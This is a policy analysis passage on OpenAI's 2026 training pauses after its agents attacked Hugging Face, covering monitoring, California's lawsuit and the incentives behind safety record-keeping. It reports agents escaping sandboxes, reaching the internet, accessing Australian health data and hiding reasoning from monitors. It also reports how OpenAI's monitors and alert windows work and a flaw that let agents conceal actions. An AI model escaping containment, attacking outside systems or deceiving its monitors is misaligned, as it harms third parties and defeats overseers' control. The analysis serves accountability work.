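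The criteria are the best documented part of the decision. By 18 August OpenAI required stronger isolation for any job that runs code written by a model. It had designed its network controls so that one compromised job or service would not by itself open a path to the internet. It required monitoring of all RL training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and it required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" throughout training. An auditor could check whether each safeguard was present, but not whether the evidence of alignment was strong enough, because OpenAI did not say how strong it had to be.

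OpenAI published impressive results on 1 September, but it offered them in support of releasing Astra, not restarting training. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick models into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. The restarted run would train later versions of Astra, and RL can change the behaviour these tests measured. If the test were run 100 times, zero attempts would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

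The breach of 20 September happened 23 days after the restart. A configuration error let a model in training get past network controls that OpenAI had meant to withstand a single failure. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that relays TechCrunch, describes what is probably the same event: an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task, and users' images leaked. OpenAI may not have finished installing the controls on that system, or may not have tested them rigorously enough before it resumed large-scale training. An entry with the test results from late August would help show which.

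OpenAI disclosed much more about the restart of 1 October. It had assigned teams of agents to break out of its research systems, and some escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Others found ways to communicate across barriers meant to separate them. OpenAI repaired the flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it resumed. In the statement that The Tribune quotes, OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that was both trivial for agents to use and hidden from its monitors. Unlike the August announcement, this describes a test with a result, though it does not rule out a difficult route or an easy one that the monitors would notice.

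On 28 September, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. It had restarted its largest run a month earlier, and it resumed training again three days after that call. It does not appear to have published such documentation for either restart.

### Who decided, and whether anyone disagreed

OpenAI has not said publicly whether the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee reviewed the restart of 28 August. The timing makes this more important, because OpenAI announced four days later that Astra was Critical, and the Preparedness Framework requires sufficient safeguards while a Critical model is in development. Somebody may have approved the run before the assessment of Astra was complete. This may have made no practical difference, since OpenAI was already applying its strictest security to Astra as a precaution.

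OpenAI was also rewriting the framework by then, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. A record of the restart would therefore have to state whether the decider applied the published framework, the unpublished requirements or both.

OpenAI has not published any objections to the pauses or the restarts. Somebody probably raised one, since the company says the new standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". An engineer might have thought the hold too long, for example, or a safety researcher too short. The closest thing to an employee's account is a remark by Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, at the Black Hat security conference in early August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports him saying that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance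 security". The remark is useful because it came about two weeks before the official disclosure, but it doesn't mention any disagreement.

### How OpenAI's account changed

In its August post, OpenAI said the two-week pause covered RL training on its latest models intended for deployment. On 1 September it described the paused work as "certain frontier training (including certain training for Astra)", which could mean the same jobs or fewer. OpenAI's statements also differ on how many large runs were on hold. The August post mentions one, but *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company the same day as referring to "runs". On 1 September OpenAI wrote that it had held back "certain larger" RL runs, then that it had restarted "the" large run. It added that it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, but readers can't tell whether any other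 large run stayed on hold.

OpenAI's explanation for the pause also changed in emphasis. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, Sam Altman said in August that OpenAI had acted because its models were improving much faster. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had shown how urgent they were. Two weeks later OpenAI said that the pause followed the incident and was meant to harden its training infrastructure. In November it again referred to the incident, this time as the point when it began rebuilding its research systems.

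These reasons are compatible, since the break-in exposed weak controls and a more capable model made weak controls more dangerous. But a developer that pauses because a forecast has crossed a threshold in its policy shows more foresight than one that is fixing its controls after its agents have attacked someone. A dated entry from July would show which reason came first.

### What OpenAI admitted and what others confirmed

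In the August post, OpenAI admitted that its monitoring before the incident had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier RL runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not covered every training run or other use of a model with tools. OpenAI had little reason to invent this admission. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, so the monitoring may well not have covered them. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told *Fortune* that closely watching agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring".

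OpenAI then extended monitoring to all RL training and evaluation with tools on models at Sol's level or above. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A dangerous action could therefore continue for about an hour after the system first flagged it.

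OpenAI put the cost at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, with large differences between workloads. Inference here means running the model, for example to generate attempts at a task. Forlini described the figure as an extra 20% on aspects of training, which a reader could mistake for a fifth of the whole training bill. In the invented RL run that crossed the European threshold, generating the attempts took $2.0 \times 10^{24}$ of the $8.0 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Monitoring would add

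$$0.20 \times (2.0 \times 10^{24}) = 4 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP,}$$

or 5% of that run. This is a real expense, but much smaller than the headline figure suggests.

Outside sources have confirmed some of the events surrounding the pauses. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra's release. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, during the October tests, and Brotli's developers have since released updated versions and published a record of the flaw. METR and Redwood's trial confirmed weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, but it did not confirm the later repairs.

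On 1 September OpenAI wrote that, according to its own retrospective tests, the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood began their trial within days of the attack and found weaknesses, and OpenAI later said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards. Its claim about the attack could still be true, since the agents might never have discovered those weaknesses, but somebody else needs to check it.

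None of this outside evidence shows that RL training stopped for two weeks, that the largest run was idle until 28 August, or that training stopped on 20 September. The public has only OpenAI's word for these claims.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic made a similar disclosure about its own conduct in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, its statement of 31 August 2026. The company had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks.

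The two companies paused different work, so the lengths of their pauses are a poor measure of which gave up more. OpenAI first described its two-week pause as covering RL training on a class of models. A developer can instead pause only its riskiest environments and continue RL in the others. Comparing the two pauses would require knowing how much compute each company had planned to use on the paused work and how much of that compute it used elsewhere.

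Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks. InfoCom, again relaying TechCrunch, reports that the company said it decided this independently of any security incidents. OpenAI gave a different reason for its September halt. If both companies are right about their own motives, it would be a mistake to count the pauses together as an industry response to the summer's break-ins.

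### Costly step or unverifiable claim

On a favourable reading, OpenAI took an expensive precaution and explained it in public. It disclosed a gap in its own monitoring, delayed parts of Astra's development, and withheld a later model while competitors were releasing theirs. Its accounts are inconsistent about scope, but none contradicts the claim that it slowed down. Many employees would have known if the claim were false, and one mentioned the slowdown before the company announced it.

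A sceptic can still object that OpenAI chose what to stop, when to resume and what to reveal. OpenAI said in August that smaller-scale training, other research and product work were continuing, so it may have moved the freed chips to other valuable work. It has not published the cost of the pauses. Experts told *Fortune* that the compute for investigating the attack probably cost between \$4 million and \$15 million, but that estimate excludes the lost training.

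OpenAI also benefits if people believe that the pauses were a large sacrifice. In August its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for tools to coordinate this kind of pacing between companies and countries. By 1 December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were proposing common standards requiring companies to show adequate safeguards before their models passed set levels of capability. OpenAI cited its pause as a sacrifice it had made without knowing whether its rivals applied comparable standards. Its argument may be sound, but it is more persuasive if the sacrifice looks large. More than five weeks after OpenAI announced that training had resumed, TechCrunch was still asking the company whether the pause was continuing.

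The evidence suggests that OpenAI did slow its scaling, but it is too weak to show that the slowdown was a real sacrifice or that the restart on 28 August was justified. The history of OpenAI's job scheduler from 20 July to 1 October, checked against bills from its chip providers, could settle how much the company gave up. The sacrifice was real if the chips set aside for the large run stood idle or went to safety work, but much smaller if OpenAI used them in August to pretrain another frontier model.

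To judge whether the restart was justified, a reviewer would need to see the approval record, including the pass marks, the test results and any objections, along with proof that the pass marks were set before the results arrived. A digital fingerprint of the pass marks, lodged with an outsider before 28 August, would provide that proof, but OpenAI has not mentioned one.

METR may get closer to this evidence than anyone else. The run it will assess under the November agreements may be the one restarted in August. If so, and if METR receives the intermediate model versions that ITPro lists among the materials open to assessors, their dates would show when training stopped and resumed. But METR is looking for misbehaviour by the model, so it would have to ask separately for evidence of the approval.

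## What courts, regulators and insiders have brought out

OpenAI told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The public learned this only because Bonta sued the company on 16 November 2026 and included the figure in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The figure was higher than any OpenAI had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

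### California's case against OpenAI

Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September. At the end of the month he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information that he can make before deciding whether to sue. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents and risks. The state alleges that OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI denies stonewalling and told Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, that it had briefed Bonta's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the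 Hugging Face attack. Both accounts could be accurate, because a briefing gives officials the company's explanation but not the internal documents they need to check it.

The suit is mainly about OpenAI's decisions to train and test dangerous models with fewer safeguards than it puts on its public products. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped, and that it broke its internal policies.

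OpenAI can reasonably answer that nobody can measure how well a model hacks if its safeguards make it refuse to try. That defence depends on whether the test environment could contain a model without those safeguards. The most useful record would be the approval of the test setup, which the outside investigators did not examine in August.

California makes its allegations "on information and belief", meaning that the state believes them but has not yet proved them. Many of them repeat OpenAI's own disclosures. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "lost control" of agents more than 80 times. This figure is stronger evidence than most of the rest, because OpenAI had no reason to exaggerate it, but its meaning is uncertain. Bonta's press statement described these as "80 known incidents", and his office also wrote of "at least 80 cyber incidents", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob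 Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). A developer can lose control of an agent without the agent attacking anyone. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed attacks. The total also depends on whether 1,200 agents sharing a message board count as one loss of control or as 1,200.

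On 16 September OpenAI had published a framework for disclosing such incidents, promising to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters. Two months later the attorney general knew of more cases than the public did. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because the company was still working out what had happened. Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026) reports that the company was searching about 50 petabytes of training and test data, month by month, using some 7,000 chips at a cost of more than \$500,000 a day. By the end of September OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. With better decision records, the searchers could have identified which tests ran with weakened safeguards and looked there first. They would still have needed to search, since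 only the agents' logs show what the agents did.

California claims that OpenAI's statements and conduct violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers a considerable number of people. Neither claim is brought directly under SB 53, although the Unfair Competition Law lets the state rely on violations of other laws. The state wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of \$2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

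The penalty could be trivial or very large. There are two named defendants, so if each of 80 losses of control were one violation, the total would be

$$80 \times 2 \times \$2{,}500 = \$400{,}000,$$

less than OpenAI was spending each day on its search. But the state may count misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld a penalty of about \$302 million against Johnson & Johnson under similar rules, because the company had sent out so many misleading marketing materials.

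The complaint names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants, along with 100 "Does", placeholders for parties the state may identify later. The state may learn who approved the July test through discovery, when each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened, though Myrow pointed out that a settlement before trial could prevent this.

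When Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, the company signed an agreement that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a *Politico* report. Records of those reviews should already exist, and the committee's minutes might show whether it considered the test environment or only the models.

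As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on either claim. Singh reports in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* that attorneys general from 15 states have asked OpenAI about the attack, and that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating the whole industry. The states have also demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack, which makes it riskier for the company to delete them.

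### Access to Australian health data

One incident in California's complaint happened before the attack on Hugging Face. In June 2026, OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites, according to IBTimes UK. Myrow describes the target as a health statistics portal, whereas California refers to foreign government databases "storing sensitive health information". These descriptions suggest very different levels of harm, since a statistics portal might hold only totals, while a patient database would contain information about individuals.

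When OpenAI discovered the access matters more for judging its decisions than when the access happened. If staff knew in June, whoever approved the July hacking test had a recent warning that agents could get out. If OpenAI discovered the access only when it searched old data after July, its monitoring had failed, but nobody had ignored a warning. California's phrase "ignored or missed" covers both. An incident record therefore needs separate dates for the access, its discovery and the notice to the Australian government. Reuters found that AI companies often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months afterwards, in some cases only after independent researchers found them.

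### Earlier releases

Late in 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, on some users of its Bing search engine in India. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review such models before deployment, but it had not reviewed this test. In October 2023, in a statement of its safety policies for a British government summit, Microsoft cited GPT-4 as a model that had gone through the joint board's review but did not mention the test in India.

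Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the test public by describing it to *The New York Times* in June 2024. His evidence was second-hand, and Microsoft at first said the test had not used any OpenAI model. It then acknowledged that some results came from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. That acknowledgement makes this the best established of the earlier cases. No regulator appears to have taken action over the test.

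OpenAI's directors had also learned of the test by chance. In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Sam Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey writes that an employee stopped a director in a hallway after a board meeting and mentioned the test. The whole board would have learned of it from a list of deployments with their approval dates.

Hagey describes two other problems with release reviews, both involving spoken claims that another source contradicted. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three changes to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found that the joint board had approved only one. The following year, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need the joint board's review. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who denied having said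 that.

The second story comes from a screenshot of Slack messages. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, included it in a long memo about Altman's conduct that he sent to the independent directors before they dismissed Altman in November 2023. Sutskever described the memo under oath in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had relied largely on screenshots from Murati and had sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. His testimony is good evidence of the memo's existence and sources, but much weaker evidence that each accusation in it was true.

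OpenAI's main reply to the board dispute was a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which examined more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the directors acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety. This is compatible with Hagey's account, since directors may well lose trust in someone who gives them wrong information about safety approvals. OpenAI did not publish a full report that would let readers check whether this happened.

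Musk is also an interested party, because he owns a competing AI company. OpenAI (2025) responded to his suit with counterclaims that accused him of trying to disrupt its future, including through a "fake takeover bid". His case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, so no verdict could settle whether a particular model had skipped a review. But in May EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, cited evidence from the spring 2026 trial when it asked Bonta to revisit his agreement with the company.

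The allegation about GPT-4o is that OpenAI rushed its safety testing. When the company launched the model on 13 May 2024, it said its evaluations had found no more than medium risk in any category. Two months later *The Washington Post* reported, citing three unnamed people, that OpenAI had squeezed a new set of safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", but admitted the launch had been stressful. An unnamed member of the team that ran the tests told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete them, but that this was not the best way to do it.

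The two sides therefore disagree more about whether a week of testing was enough than about the timetable. A decision record could help answer that if it included the planned length of testing, when OpenAI set the launch date, and any tests staff shortened or dropped.

The allegation has since reached the courts. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google event. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death. Other private suits over GPT-4o followed, including Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Altman. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses both of ignoring safety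 warnings from inside and outside the company. No court appears to have decided whether OpenAI tested GPT-4o adequately.

### What insiders add

In November 2026 *Axios* published a report based on more than two dozen sources, most of them apparently at or close to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, the sources said that some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers, or had given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. They also said that the models had been difficult or impossible to control during some tests. Some insiders wanted new training to stop, and some feared that their leaders would put profit before safety.

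OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. In the replies IBTimes UK reported, neither company disputed the descriptions of the tests.

Insiders can report things a company has no reason to write down, such as a worry that people discuss at lunch but not in meetings. They can also tell an investigator that a document exists. The employee in the hallway did this for OpenAI's directors, who could then ask for the approval. A regulator who doesn't know a test took place won't think to demand its records.

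Many of the two dozen sources may have heard about the same few tests, so their accounts may not be independent. Unless they name the model, the date and the test, an outsider can't compare their statements with a log, and the company can't easily refute them. Kokotajlo was only one source, with second-hand information, but he named a country, a product and a missing approval, so Microsoft could check his claim. The company eventually had to correct its denial.

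In May 2024, *Vox* reported that departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company. OpenAI then released former employees from these terms. According to NPR, California now alleges that the company has discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. This allegation is also untested.

Current protections favour reports to officials. SB 53 bars retaliation against staff working on the most serious risks who report a grave danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. It could therefore protect such an employee for answering Bonta's public appeal for information, but not for calling *Axios*. Other laws may help in some cases. The European Union extended its whistleblower rules to breaches of the AI Act in August 2026. The AI Whistleblower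 Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, does not appear to have become law.

These limits affect what the public hears. An engineer with a precise, documented complaint has good reason to take it to the attorney general, whose investigation may stay confidential for months. Journalists are more likely to hear general worries from people who leave out details that would identify them.

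### The incentive to write less

OpenAI gave Bonta's office a candid figure, and he used it against the company in court. That may have been proper, but lawyers at other AI companies will have noticed. Helen Garside's invented entry on RL run 7 carries the same risk of being used in court. If model K later harmed someone, the victim's lawyer would want that page more than any other company document.

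Companies in other industries have responded to this risk by writing less. Google set many employees' chats to disappear after 24 hours and trained staff to copy lawyers into sensitive emails. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, and wrote that he was "taken aback by the lengths" to which the company went to avoid a paper trail. He did not penalise Google for this, so a company reading the judgment could conclude that the practice was embarrassing but effective.

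Cybersecurity offers closer evidence. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2022), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with data breaches. They found that lawyers often take charge of the investigation so that attorney-client privilege covers it. Some lawyers tell the technical investigators not to write a final report, or to leave out recommendations, because a recommendation can later show what the company should have done earlier. This leaves the company with less to learn from. At the invented company, a lawyer might replace Owen Pratt's objection with "discussed with counsel, 6 March", which would keep the date but omit his warning about the scoring program.

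Using a lawyer doesn't always keep a document secret. After Capital One's 2019 data breach, the bank's lawyers commissioned a report from the security firm Mandiant. A federal court ordered the bank to hand it over because the bank would have needed much the same report for business reasons anyway. An ordinary approval of a training run is even harder to describe as legal work. But Schwarcz and his colleagues found that such rulings made lawyers more cautious about what investigators wrote and who could read it.

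### How records can reduce liability

The opposite argument is that a company with no record has little to defend itself with. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, shareholders sued the company's directors for failing to oversee safety. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed the main claim to proceed, partly because the board's minutes and papers showed no regular discussion of aircraft safety before the first crash. The directors settled for \$237.5 million, which insurers paid. OpenAI Group is also a Delaware corporation, so its directors could face the same kind of claim.

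A record made at the time is also more convincing than an explanation prepared for a trial. Negligence usually depends on whether someone took reasonable care, and the smaller run and the stopping conditions in Garside's entry would help her show that she took it.

Good records tend to protect a company that decides carefully and expose one that doesn't, which is what the public should want. But a company has to choose its record-keeping policy before it knows which entry will end up in court. If its lawyers expect one damaging entry to do more harm than a hundred reassuring ones could prevent, they will advise writing less, even if most of the company's decisions are sound. Nobody appears to have measured how AI developers weigh this tradeoff in practice.

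Retention duties help only with documents that someone has written. Federal courts can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to a company that destroyed them to keep them from the other side, but there is no record to destroy if an employee telephones a colleague instead of writing. A law would therefore need to require developers to record their decisions in named fields, including one for objections, so that leaving it blank would be a visible omission. If every large developer had to keep such records, a candid company would also be at less of a disadvantage to a silent one.

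Lawmakers could also protect some safety reviews from use in lawsuits. American law bars people who sue over an air crash from using the National Transportation Safety Board's report as evidence, although they can use the facts its investigators collect. A 2005 federal law similarly protects analyses of medical errors that hospitals send to approved patient safety organisations, but not patients' records. California's courts recognise only privileges that a statute or the constitution provides, so a company there could not count on a judge to create one for AI safety reviews.

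Such a protection should be narrow. In 1992 a federal appeals court refused to let a cruise company withhold its routine safety reviews from an injured crew member. The court said companies have many other reasons to carry out such reviews and seldom stop doing them because a court might see them. By the same reasoning, approvals of training runs should stay available to courts, while a review written afterwards to learn from a mistake could receive limited protection.

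| Document about RL run 7 | Can a court usually obtain it now? | Under a narrow protection |
|---|---|---|
| Garside's entry, with Pratt's objection | Yes | Yes |
| The test report of 5 March and the 200 attempts | Yes | Yes |
| A lawyer's advice on whether the extension broke company policy | No | No |
| A later review of why staff missed three altered tests | Yes, unless the company prepared it mainly for legal reasons | No, provided a safety regulator has received it |

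Protecting the review, as in the last row, means that someone harmed by model K could lose access to the clearest explanation of what went wrong and would have to reconstruct it from the first two documents. A company might also label every awkward paper a "review". If the protection began only once the regulator had the review, this would be limited, because the company would have to show an official any paper it wanted to hide from a court.

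Which official receives it also matters. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot fine airlines; a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, does that. Bonta's office asked OpenAI for its account of the incidents and also sued the company. A developer would probably be more candid with a body that could not take it to court, but that body would need its own power to demand answers, or the developer could refuse.
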